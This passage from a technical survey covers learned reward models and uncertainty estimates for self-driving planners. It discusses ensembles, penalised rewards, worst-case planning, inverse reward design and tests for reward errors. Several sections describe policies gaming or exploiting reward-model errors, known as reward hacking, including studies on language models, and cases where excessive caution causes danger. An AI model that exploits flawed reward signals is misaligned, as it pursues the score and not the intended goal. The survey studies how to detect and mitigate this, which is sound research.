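Random starting weights alone do little to make reward models differ from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from combining models pretrained separately than from combining models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in their reward training. For driving, this suggests combining models with different vision networks and, where possible, different sensors. Training each model on a random resample of the same recordings doesn't add missing events. If no lorry brakes hard in the recordings, none will in any resample. Recordings from other cities would help only if they contain the missing events or drivers there behave differently.

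Adding failure cases addresses the gap. A developer could simulate lorries braking in front of cars at many different distances and label each plan by what happened. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) shows how added plans can fit into training. It trains the scorer on both specially designed trajectories and a planner's own candidates, but scores only the planner's candidates at run time, so the added trajectories don't slow the car's computer. The scorer still misses whatever its training target, EPDMS, leaves out.

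Running the ensemble in the car takes more computation. *NTR* (2026) combined two copies of a driving planner that differed only in their random seeds, which roughly doubled it. Methods that need less computation share more of the network between the copies, so the copies also have more mistakes in common.

| Method | Approximate computation for each plan | What the scores share |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | Five times one network | Training data and labels |
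| Five small heads on one network | Slightly more than one network | Also the features extracted from the image |
| Dropout throughout, 20 passes | 20 times one network | Also a single set of trained weights |
| Bayesian last layer | One network and a small matrix calculation | Also the features extracted from the image |

An intermediate option is for the ensemble members to share a network, with each member having its own small set of adjustments throughout it. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which this method resisted reward hacking better than separate heads alone.

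If one reward network takes 30 milliseconds to run, running five in a row takes 150, which is too slow for a car's controller that needs a decision every 100. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs about five times the computing hardware. These limits apply only when the car uses the reward model to choose between plans. A developer who uses it only for training can run all five networks in a data centre.

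## Using reward uncertainty in training and planning

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from the score. If several reward models give a plan a mean score $\bar r$ with a spread of $u$, the *penalised reward* is

$$r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda u$$

where λ sets how much predicted reward the developer will give up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. A planner can rank its candidates by this number, and reinforcement learning can use it as the training reward.

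Suppose plan A has a mean score of 0.90 and a spread of 0.30, while plan B has a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.05.

| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |

A leads by 0.10 on the mean and has 0.25 more spread, so B wins once λ exceeds 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

Choosing B may look like throwing reward away, since A has the higher average score. But a high score with a large spread is more likely to be a lucky error. Suppose the true quality of ordinary plans averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that scoring errors are normally distributed. The best estimate of a plan's quality is then

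$$0.6 + \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + u^2}\,(\bar r - 0.6)$$

which gives 0.69 for A and 0.79 for B. On these assumptions B is the better plan on average, even for a developer who doesn't mind risk. Most developers do mind, because a plan that turns out much worse than predicted may hit someone, while one that turns out much better only makes the trip a little smoother.

The penalty is only as reliable as the spread it is based on. If all the models overrate tailgating by a similar amount, their spread is small and the penalty barely lowers the plan's score.

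### A driving planner trained on a penalised reward

Zeng and colleagues built the penalty into a complete planner, Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning (RITP). RITP learns a reward from recorded driving, subtracts the reward's uncertainty from it, and trains a policy on the result by reinforcement learning. The inverse reinforcement learning planners described earlier did not include this last step.

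The reward comes from a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input bear on one another. It receives the map and the position and speed of every road user at one moment, and gives that moment a reward. This removes the need for a list of hand-made features combined in a weighted sum. The reward of a whole trajectory, $R(\zeta)$, adds up 80 such moments over eight seconds. Training then follows the maximum-entropy recipe, making the human's trajectory ζ more probable than sampled alternatives ζ′:

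$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1.1^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} 1.1^{R(\zeta')}}$$

Zeng and colleagues replaced the usual base, *e*, with 1.1 because training converged better. They predicted the moments that follow from each trajectory by assuming that the car obeys a simple motion model and that everyone else moves as recorded.

Dropout supplies the uncertainty. The network scores each predicted moment ten times with a dropout probability of 0.1, and the training reward for a plan is

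$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{80}\big(\tilde r_j - \lambda\,\tilde u_j\big), \qquad \tilde u_j = 1 + \mathrm{Var}_j, \qquad \lambda = 1.5$$

where $\tilde r_j$ is the average of the ten scores and Var*ⱼ* is their variance. The 1 is the constant allowance for aleatoric uncertainty. It deducts 120 points from every eight-second plan, so it can't change which plan ranks first.

This formula subtracts the variance, whereas the worked example above subtracted the spread. The variances of plans A and B are 0.09 and 0.0025, so B now wins only when λ exceeds 1.14. That threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. If every score were ten times as large, the variances would be a hundred times as large and the threshold would fall to 0.114. Using 1.1 instead of *e* as the base has a similar effect, because the rewards must then be about 10.5 times as large to express the same probabilities. A λ of 1.5 with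 base 1.1 is therefore equivalent to about 16 with base *e*, so a reader can't judge from λ alone whether the penalty is mild or severe.

The policy learns from this reward indirectly, through two *critic* networks that predict a trajectory's long-run return. The critics' training targets use the lower of the two estimates to counter overestimation. In each state, a sampler generates up to 230,000 alternatives to the policy's own plan, and the policy learns to imitate the one that one of the critics scores highest. Zeng and colleagues adopted this method because a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to converge with the same network and produced trajectories made of disordered points.

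The uncertainty penalty doesn't cover the critic's uncertainty about the alternative plans it chooses among. The car drives only the policy's own plan, so the critic has to extrapolate to score the alternatives. If the errors in its scores were independent and normally distributed, the critic would overrate the highest-scoring of 230,000 equally good candidates by about 4.5 standard errors on average.

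After training, a separate program refines each of the network's plans before the car follows it. The program simulates up to 1,500 candidate trajectories and scores them on hand-written rules for safety, traffic law and progress, and on how close they are to the network's plan. It then smooths the path and speed of the best trajectory under constraints on collisions, vehicle motion and traffic rules. If the smoothing fails, the car follows the lane centre at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model. In one dense scene the refinement took 2.6 seconds per plan, compared with 0.06 seconds for the network. Zeng and colleagues wrote the program in Python and expect a C++ version to be much faster.

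RITP was trained and tested on 10,000 nuPlan scenarios. In the table, QCMAE is an imitation planner with the same network design as RITP's policy, and PLUTO is a leading imitation planner with its own rule-based safety check.

| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reactive traffic | No at-fault collision, replayed | Comfort, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
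| QCMAE | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| RITP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| PLUTO | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

RITP more than doubles QCMAE's score and nearly matches PLUTO. The ablations, run on a separate validation set, show where the gain came from. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Version | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, plans one second ahead | 0.02 | 0.04 |
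| RITP training, plans eight seconds ahead | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Starts from the trained imitation planner | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Also learns to predict other road users | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Adds the refinement program | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In replayed traffic, the refinement program accounts for 0.38 of the final score of 0.84. QCMAE had no such program, so the large gap between it and RITP is mostly due to RITP's use of written rules.

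None of RITP's ablations isolates the uncertainty penalty. Every version that includes RITP's training applies the penalty with λ = 1.5, and no version replaces the learned reward with a hand-written one. The penalty may have improved the policy, made it worse or had no effect. Finding out would require training runs that differ only in λ, including one with λ = 0, and the refinement program would have to be switched off so that it doesn't mask differences between the policies.

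### Not knowing what will happen next

RITP's variance measures uncertainty about the reward of a predicted situation but not about the prediction itself, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A planner may predict exactly how the car will cross a verge but not how much people would object, in which case asking people to judge more plans would help. At a merge, it may be clear that a collision should have a very low reward but unclear whether the other driver will yield. The planner then needs more recordings of traffic, or another second to observe the other car.

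Henaff, Canziani and LeCun penalised the second kind of uncertainty in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019). They trained a network on traffic-camera recordings of a busy American motorway to predict how the traffic around a car would develop after each of its actions. They then trained a driving policy entirely on the network's predictions. Their hand-written cost penalised the policy for coming too close to other vehicles and for straying from its lane.

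A policy trained this way can find actions for which the prediction network wrongly forecasts an empty road. This is similar to gaming a reward model, except that the written cost may be sensible and the error is in the predicted traffic. The team therefore ran the prediction network several times with dropout and added the variance of the predicted states to the cost, so the policy learned to prefer actions whose consequences the network could predict consistently. Policies trained with this penalty drove much better in the team's tests than those trained without it, so a comparison supports the penalty here, unlike with RITP. The tests replayed recorded traffic that couldn't react to the car.

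The penalty makes sense when the prediction network lacks data. It is harder to justify for ordinary unpredictability, which the expected return already includes. In the earlier motorway example, overtaking returned 10 if it succeeded and following the lorry returned 6. Suppose a crash returns −300 and happens once in 5,000 attempts. Overtaking then has an expected return of 9.94 and a standard deviation of 4.4, almost all from the rare crash. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 5.55, so the car stays behind the lorry. If −300 was the right value for a crash, the expected return already accounts for the crash, and the deduction counts it twice. If −300 was too small a penalty, changing it directly would be clearer than using λ to compensate.

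### Planning for the worst plausible case

A developer with several models can also ignore their average and judge each plan by its lowest score. Filos, Tigas and colleagues did this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained an ensemble of networks on expert driving, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given trajectory *y* in scene *x*. The cautious version of their planner chooses

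$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(\text{goal} \mid y)\Big]$$

where $q_k$ is the estimate from network *k* and the second term favours trajectories that lead towards the destination. One network that considers a trajectory very unlikely can therefore veto it. In simulated scenes unlike the training data, such as roundabouts and hills, this worked better than relying on a single network. It didn't prevent every failure, and the team also built a version that asks a human expert for help when the networks disagree.

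The models in that planner disagree about what an expert would do. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and four co-authors published in 2017, applies worst-case planning to the reward itself. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, on the assumption that the designer tested it in certain situations and liked the resulting behaviour. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the driving they produced in those situations. The probability that the designer really wanted weights *w* is

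$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the prior, β measures how reliably designers choose good rewards, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. If the written reward led to short delays and wide gaps, weights that reward both become more probable. If the designer's tests included no flooded roads, the features contain no water, so the weight on driving through water stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. Treating the written reward literally would instead set that weight to zero.

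Suppose a car reaches a flooded stretch of road and can either drive through it or take a detour that adds 20 seconds, with a penalty of one point per second. Three reward weights for the water are equally plausible.

| Plan | Water costs 0 | Water costs 5 | Water costs 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0 | −5 | −50 | −18.3 | −50 |
| Detour | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

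Driving through scores higher than the detour under both the written reward and the average, but the worst-case planner takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed the same effect in small grid worlds, where a robot met a type of terrain that the reward's designer had not considered.

Worst-case planning needs a common zero for the rewards it compares. Suppose the reward that treats water as harmless also subtracted 100 from every plan. The ranking of plans under that reward would not change, but both plans would now get their lowest totals from it, −100 for driving through and −120 for the detour, so the planner would drive into the flood. The 2017 method avoids this by giving a reference outcome the same value under every candidate reward before comparing them.

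The set of plausible rewards also needs limits. If one reward in the set penalizes detours as heavily as another penalizes water, the route through water and the detour around it both have a very bad worst case.

Liu and colleagues limit the set to true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is *r* in the situations that a reference policy encounters, and train the policy against the worst of them. The worst reward penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference did, as far as the correlation allows. Training then amounts to raising the lower bound, given earlier, on the gain in true reward. This bound rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls as the policy's behaviour moves further from the reference, as measured by χ². The table gives the bound for an imitation policy, which serves as the reference, and for two invented alternatives. The modest one gains 0.5 in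 proxy reward with a χ² of 0.5, and the bold one gains 1 with a χ² of 2.5.

| Assumed *r* | Reference | Modest policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0** | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0 | **0.10** | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.23 | **0.37** |

The best choice changes with *r*, but nobody can measure *r* without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of *r* ranged from 0.3 in a traffic simulation to 0.9 in blood-glucose control.

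They also offer a narrower version for developers who know which features matter but not how to weight them. It considers only weighted sums of those features, which rules out implausible rewards and shows which features a policy neglects most. But it lost much of its advantage when the true reward contained a feature missing from the list, such as journey time in the traffic simulation. A driving reward with no term for the route command would have the same kind of gap.

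The five test environments cover the ramp-merging task described earlier, pandemic policy, glucose control, a grid world and a language model, and none involves driving a car from sensor data. The evaluation excludes trajectories that enter situations the reference policy never visited, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit, and reports their frequency separately. Longer training of the network that compares the two policies reduced such visits considerably, so the protection depends on how well that network recognises unfamiliar situations.

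### Discounting rewards and choosing familiar answers

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here μ is the average predicted value of an action, σ_m is the disagreement between value networks, and σ_h is the disagreement between human raters. If the expression in brackets equals the spread in the earlier choice, plan B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.51. Unlike subtraction, this formula can shrink a positive value but never make it negative, which Singha argues makes learning more stable.

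When values are negative, the formula raises the scores of uncertain actions instead of lowering them. With λ at 1, an action worth −10 with no uncertainty keeps its score, while one worth −10 with an uncertainty of 1 rises to −5. Many driving rewards are negative near a collision, so a developer would have to shift them above zero before applying the formula, and the size of the shift would affect the ranking.

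Singha's main tests used grid worlds with trap squares, which give the agent 4 points although the true objective penalises them. In the smallest grid, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode and the discounted version almost never. But the test was partly designed so that the uncertainty signal would mark the traps, because one of the three simulated raters gave them wildly varying rewards. Without the raters' disagreement, visits rose to about four. The discounted version's true return also stayed negative, at −4.0, although reaching the goal earns 10 points. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the averages in its own table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. It also tests two simulated walking robots, but none of these experiments involve driving.

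Pessimistic selection makes a similar deduction when choosing among finished candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a method that normally rewards exploration. A small network learns to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. It predicts them well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for strange ones, so its error works as a measure of strangeness. In exploration, a large error earns a bonus. Here it becomes a deduction:

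$$r_{\text{pess}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(y) - T(y)\big\|^2$$

where *T*(*y*) stands for the reward model's features and *P*(*y*) for the small network's prediction of them. This needs one extra network and no ensemble.

The tests used a language model that generated up to 512 answers to each question. On school mathematics problems, choosing by reward alone reached 79.3 per cent correct at the best number of answers but fell to 71.5 per cent with all 512. With the deduction, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with all 512. On a harder set of general reasoning problems, reward alone ended at 1.7 per cent, reward with the deduction at 11.0 per cent, and the deduction alone, which chooses the most typical answer, at 22.1 per cent. Including the reward therefore lowered accuracy on the harder set.

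A version that predicted the features of a random network worked much worse, so the features need to come from a network that has learned about the task. Surprisingly, larger prediction networks also gave worse results, because they became good at predicting the features of strange answers too and no longer flagged them.

A driving planner could use the same method by training the small network on the imitation policy's plans. But the deduction would measure how unusual a plan is, not how wrong its score is. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalised answer was wrong and had also ignored the required format, and they suggest the format probably made it look unusual. Using a clear verge to avoid a fallen load would also look unusual, so the method would share a weakness with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy.

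### When caution makes the driving worse

All of these methods favour actions that are common in the reward models' training data, and stopping is very common in driving data. This can be dangerous if a load falls off a lorry on a motorway while another lorry is following close behind. Reward models trained mostly on city streets, where stopping for an obstacle is safe, may confidently give stopping a high reward even though the lorry behind could hit the car.

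| Plan | Mean | Spread | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Move to the hard shoulder | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With λ at 2, the car stops in front of the lorry. The more cautious setting leads to the more dangerous choice because the models' reward estimates for stopping have low uncertainty, even though their training data doesn't show what happens when someone stops here. Worst-case planning has the same problem unless one of its models accounts for the danger from behind. Stopping is a safe default in a car park but can be deadly on a motorway or a level crossing.

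Milder overcaution can also be a problem. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) points out that a car much more cautious than human drivers may surprise other people, which can cause danger. RITP may be an example. Before refinement, its policy avoided at-fault collisions in 77 per cent of validation scenarios with replayed traffic, compared with 55 per cent of test scenarios for QCMAE, but it scored only 0.59 for distance along the route, compared with QCMAE's 0.76. The uncertainty penalty may have taught the policy to hold back, or the learned reward may have undervalued progress, but we can't tell which without a run at λ = 0.

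Caution can also cancel the benefit of a learned reward, as TOAD's safeguards did with the weaker scorers. A planner that deviates from the imitation policy only when its confidence is high will rarely deviate, so reinforcement learning adds little to imitation.

The right λ depends on how unreliable the reward model is, which the developer doesn't know. Yu and colleagues found that weights on the deduction of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best on school mathematics, where 0 means using only the reward and 1 only the deduction. On the harder reasoning problems, using only the deduction worked best. A developer who tuned the weight on the familiar school problems would have set it too low for the harder, unfamiliar ones, where protection against reward errors mattered most.

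Where a reward model copies PDMS, developers can at least tune λ against the real score. They can run the planner with several values of λ, compute the true PDMS of the plans it chooses, and keep the value that scores best, including on a set of unusual scenes. They should generate as many candidates as the finished planner will, since a larger search finds more plans that the reward model overrates. For a reward learned from human judgement, developers can ask people to judge the chosen plans, though this is slow. Neither test would fix the motorway example unless the scenes include vehicles that approach from behind and can hit the car.

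The penalty doesn't affect the choice when every option is equally uncertain. If stopping and moving over both had a spread of 0.20, the car would choose the one with the higher mean reward, whatever the value of λ. In a situation where none of its models is reliable, the car still has to act, and penalising the reward can't provide the missing knowledge.

### When uncertainty is a reason to act

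Sometimes the car can get that knowledge by moving. Suppose it is waiting to pull out of a side street, a parked van blocks its view of the road, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a cyclist is coming. Pulling out earns 10 points if the road is clear and loses 100 if the car hits the cyclist. The expected return of pulling out at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. Waiting returns 0. Creeping forward until the car can see past the van loses 1 point for the delay. The car then pulls out only if the road is clear, so the expected return is 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7.

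Creeping scores highest without any special reward for information because the calculation allows the car to see more and revise its plan. A planner that commits to one fixed trajectory for the next few seconds can't count this benefit, so it evaluates creeping as just a slow way of pulling out. Adding an uncertainty penalty could lower creeping's score further, since a car with its nose past a parked van is a less familiar situation than a car waiting at the line.

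*Active inference*, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, includes the value of information in the objective. Engström and colleagues, from Waymo and two universities, use it to model human drivers. Their simulated driver compares possible action sequences π over the next four seconds and chooses those with the lowest *expected free energy*:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

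*P*(*o*) gives a high probability to observations *o* that the driver prefers, such as moving near the speed limit and not colliding, so the pragmatic value works like an ordinary reward. *Q* is the driver's belief about the state *s* of the road, including what is out of view. The epistemic value is the average change in that belief after new observations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is zero for an action that reveals nothing.

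At the blocked junction, seeing past the van would show whether a cyclist is coming. If the chance of a cyclist is 20 per cent, the value of that information is −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.50. The pragmatic values below are invented.

| Action | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Creep forward | −1.2 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Pull out at once | −4.0 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

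Creeping has the lowest free energy, although its pragmatic value is slightly worse than that of waiting. If it is dark and the driver would judge correctly only 80 per cent of the time whether a cyclist is there, the epistemic value of creeping falls to 0.13 and its free energy rises to 1.07, so the driver waits. Under this formula, uncertainty adds to an action's value only to the extent that the action is expected to remove it.

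Engström and colleagues tested the model on driving past an object that may hide a pedestrian and on glancing between the road and a phone. They report that human-like caution appears in both cases without separate rules for each. Older experiments also suggest that drivers manage their uncertainty. In the best known, Senders and colleagues gave drivers a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. Drivers went faster when the blocked periods were short. When they could open the visor themselves, they opened it more often at higher speeds.

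One drawback of using expected free energy as the objective for a real car is that it gives information a fixed value in terms of progress and safety, even if the information could not change what the car does next. In the cyclist calculation, by contrast, seeing past the van is valuable only because the car will act on what it sees. The designer must also choose how strongly the driver prefers each observation, which brings back the problem of choosing reward weights.

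Uncertainty should therefore count against an action that commits the car before it can learn more, especially if a mistake would be serious, as when pulling out without a clear view. It should count in favour of an action that will reduce the uncertainty in time to affect a later decision, provided the action is safe whatever the car discovers. Creeping forward meets this condition only if the car can stop before its nose reaches the cyclist's path.

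Training on recorded or simulated scenes changes the balance, because a bad plan there hurts nobody. A policy that avoids everything unfamiliar in training also never learns which unfamiliar manoeuvres are good. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, therefore give their policy a bonus for uncertainty. Their network predicts future camera and depth images as well as a trajectory. If it is unsure what the cameras would see after a plan, the plan is probably unlike the human driving in its training data. The reward for a plan is

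$$R = \begin{cases} \text{PDMS} + \lambda b & \text{if PDMS} > 0.9 \\ \text{PDMS} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *b* is the uncertainty of the image predictions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The threshold prevents the policy from earning the bonus with crashes, which are also unfamiliar.

The bonus seems to detect new manoeuvres. Sheng and colleagues altered the human trajectory in 1,000 scenes of driving straight ahead. Changing only the speed moved the trajectory 5.8 metres from the original on average, but the altered trajectory received a bonus of 0.04, compared with 0.29 when a change of direction moved it 2.2 metres.

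The bonus had little effect on the driving score. Reinforcement learning on PDMS alone raised the policy's score from 88.50 to 90.19, and adding the bonus raised it to 90.36. Training with the bonus alone reached only 88.53. Sheng and colleagues do not report variation between training runs, so the gain of 0.17 could be chance. PDMS on ordinary scenes may also be a poor test of exploration, which should help in unusual scenes.

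The threshold also depends entirely on PDMS to separate safe unfamiliar plans from unsafe ones. Zhu and colleagues' wrong-way plans had almost the same PDMS as the correct ones, and driving against the traffic is rare in human recordings, so the bonus would probably favour it. Sheng and colleagues' policy did not learn to drive the wrong way, since it scores 99.6 per cent for driving direction on NAVSIM's second version. Including driving direction in the threshold would still be a simple precaution.

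## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

No one has written down the true objective, so developers can't measure how far a learned reward departs from it. High accuracy on held-out labels is weak evidence that the reward is right, because those labels usually come from the same raters, rule or language model as the training labels and have the same gaps. Developers can still test the reward on situations where the right answer is clear without a full definition of good driving. For example, they can check from geometry whether a plan hits a parked van, and some pairs of plans are so unequal that everyone picks the same one. These tests can reveal faults, but a reward that passes them all may still be wrong in other situations.

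### Pairs with an obvious answer

The easiest test to run uses pairs of plans with a clear-cut better choice, such as stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing or driving on. The developer shows each pair to several raters, keeps the pairs on which they all agree, and counts how often the reward model scores the plan they rejected higher. Even a few such errors count as a failure, because training will reinforce the plans that the model overrates. The set also has to be fairly large, because a model that makes no errors on 300 pairs could still have an error rate of up to about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

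A reward model can do well on the test by learning a shortcut, so the developer should try some crude rules on the same pairs, such as "prefer the slower plan" or "prefer the human driver's plan". If a crude rule does about as well as the reward model, the test needs more pairs on which that rule is wrong, such as one where the slower plan stops on a level crossing. If the reward model's mistakes cluster in those pairs, it has probably learned the shortcut.

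### Constructed crashes and near misses

Driving recordings contain almost no crashes, but a developer can create simulated ones by editing recorded plans. For example, if a plan passes a parked van with 1.5 metres to spare, the developer can move it closer in 10-centimetre steps until the car overlaps the van, and score every version. The score should start to fall when the gap becomes uncomfortable and drop sharply at contact. The reward model fails if the score stays flat through the collision, or if a closer pass scores higher than a wider one. This test can show where the errors are, which an average such as DriveReward's 81 per cent accuracy on collisions can't. The developer should repeat it with later and later braking, and with vehicles beside and behind the car, where the reward model's camera may not see them.

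The test should also include small heading errors. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied planners that fail to turn at ordinary junctions in simulation. When they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, three planners failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. The team also reran 71 failed turns, rotating each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by a degree or two. The car then completed 36 of the turns without incident, compared with three when the plans were rotated in a random direction.

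Rotating a 20-metre plan by 2 degrees moves its end sideways by only 0.7 metres. If a reward model gives the original and rotated plans the same score, a policy can't learn from that score to correct the rotation. PDMS gives both plans full marks for drivable area if they stay on the road for four seconds, so a model trained to copy PDMS may well give them the same score.

### The crash rate the reward tolerates

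The indifference-point calculation also works for a learned reward, but the developer has to measure the scores that go into it. Under PDMS, a fast plan that scores 1 when it succeeds beats a careful plan that scores 0.917 as long as it crashes in fewer than one scene in twelve. If the reward model gives crashing plans an average score of *c* instead of 0, the limit on the probability of crashing becomes

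$$\frac{1 - 0.917}{1 - c}$$

If the model misses one crash in five and gives the missed crashes the full score, *c* is 0.2 and the limit rises from 8.3 to 10.4 per cent.

Both figures are per four-second scene. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 44 metres per scene, so the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km is about one crash in 19 million scenes. Any reward built like PDMS will fail this test by a huge margin. The developer then has to raise the crash penalty or prevent crashes outside the reward.

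### Uncertainty in unfamiliar scenes

To test the uncertainty estimate, the developer can leave one kind of scene, such as roundabouts, out of the training data and then score plans for those scenes. The estimate fails if the scores are often wrong but the spread is no larger than in familiar scenes. An estimate that is well calibrated on ordinary scenes can still fail this test.

The test should also include scenes that arise when the policy itself drives. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that times to collision were substantially lower in the closed-loop driving of SimLingo, a planner for the CARLA simulator, than in its training data. A reward model trained on the same recordings would therefore have few examples of near-collisions, where its scores matter most. Developers can save these situations from simulated drives and check the reward model's spread and errors on them.

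### Training with rising pressure

The tests so far use a fixed set of plans, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The developer therefore has to train a policy on the reward for longer than the final system will need. They also have to plot the learned score beside a measure that comes from neither the reward model nor its labels, such as new raters' judgements or the failure rate in a simulator.

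The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a policy on a reward learned from human comparisons. At each checkpoint, new raters compare the policy's plans with those of the original imitation policy in 400 scenes.

| Training steps | Learned score | Raters who prefer the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 64% |
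| 4,000 | 0.86 | 58% |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 46% |

The learned score rises throughout, but the raters' preference falls after 2,000 steps. With 400 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between 62 and 64 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 64 to 46 per cent is too large for that. By the last checkpoint, the policy may be worse than the one it started from, even though it has the highest learned score in the table.

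The developer could stop at 1,000 steps, which gives nearly the best result with less drift from the imitation policy. The developer can also check what changed between 2,000 and 8,000 steps. If the policy began to merge into smaller gaps, for example, the developer can collect comparisons of such merges, retrain the reward model and redraw the curve. Each round needs new scenes, because repeatedly choosing the checkpoint that does best on the same 400 scenes starts to fit the policy to them. For a planner that selects among candidates, the horizontal axis can be the number of candidates, and no policy training is needed.

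A rise in the independent measure can also mislead, because longer training can improve a policy regardless of the new reward or data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their own planner on recoveries from deliberate errors, and also disturbed the route instructions. Two versions completed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns on one benchmark than the planners they started from. The team then trained a comparison planner for the same number of steps with no new data. It showed much of the same gain, and none of the planners trained on the recoveries was clearly better. A pressure curve needs the same kind of comparison, such as a policy trained for the extra steps on ordinary imitation.

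### Separate components and closed-loop driving

The sixth test is to list every component of the score before and after training, including any the reward leaves out. If the total rises while comfort or lane keeping falls, the test has failed, unless the developer has decided to accept that trade-off. For pass-or-fail components, the list should also include the underlying measurement, such as peak braking in metres per second squared, because almost every plan passes the comfort check in PDMS.

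Results should also be reported separately for each kind of manoeuvre. Gao and colleagues found that two planners, garage and WA-JEPA, had the same overall score of 0.46 in the HUGSIM simulator, but garage completed 51 per cent of the turns and WA-JEPA completed 68 per cent.

The last test is to run the trained policy in closed loop and compare it mainly with the imitation policy it started from. If it fails more often than that policy, it doesn't pass. One drive per scene isn't enough. When Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds, most planners succeeded from some starts and failed from others on between 23 and 41 per cent of turns. On another simulator, changing the controller that follows the plan halved the number of turns that the team's own planner completed. If the improvement disappears after a small change in the start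 or the controller, the policy has probably adapted to the test setup.

### What the benchmarks can show

Most developers would run these tests on existing benchmarks, but the most popular one, NAVSIM, no longer separates good planners well. Yang and colleagues collected PDMS results for 21 planners refined after imitation learning, and 18 scored between 89 and 92. They warn that such small differences are hard to tell from random variation. Harder scenes separate the planners better. EponaV2 and SpanVLA score 90.4 and 90.3 on the ordinary test, but 52.0 and 40.1 on NAVSIM's difficult scenes.

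Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and closed-loop driving score across eight planners, but much of it comes from the difference between weak and strong planners. Among the five planners with a PDMS of at least 88.6, the correlation works out to only 0.6. Closed-loop scores are also noisy, and the same planner can vary by about 5 points between runs on Bench2Drive. Distance from the human path did much worse than PDMS. Its correlation with driving score was −0.36 across seven planners, while a useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1.

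The progress component predicted the closed-loop score best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision component. This gap doesn't mean that collisions matter less, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little variation to correlate with the closed-loop score. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. The product of the collision, drivable-area and progress components predicted the ranking as well as the full PDMS did.

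There is less evidence on EPDMS, which Wang and colleagues did not analyse separately. Five planners in their data have both an EPDMS and a Bench2Drive score, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.4. Five planners are too few to establish much, but the correlation gives no reason to prefer EPDMS as a predictor.

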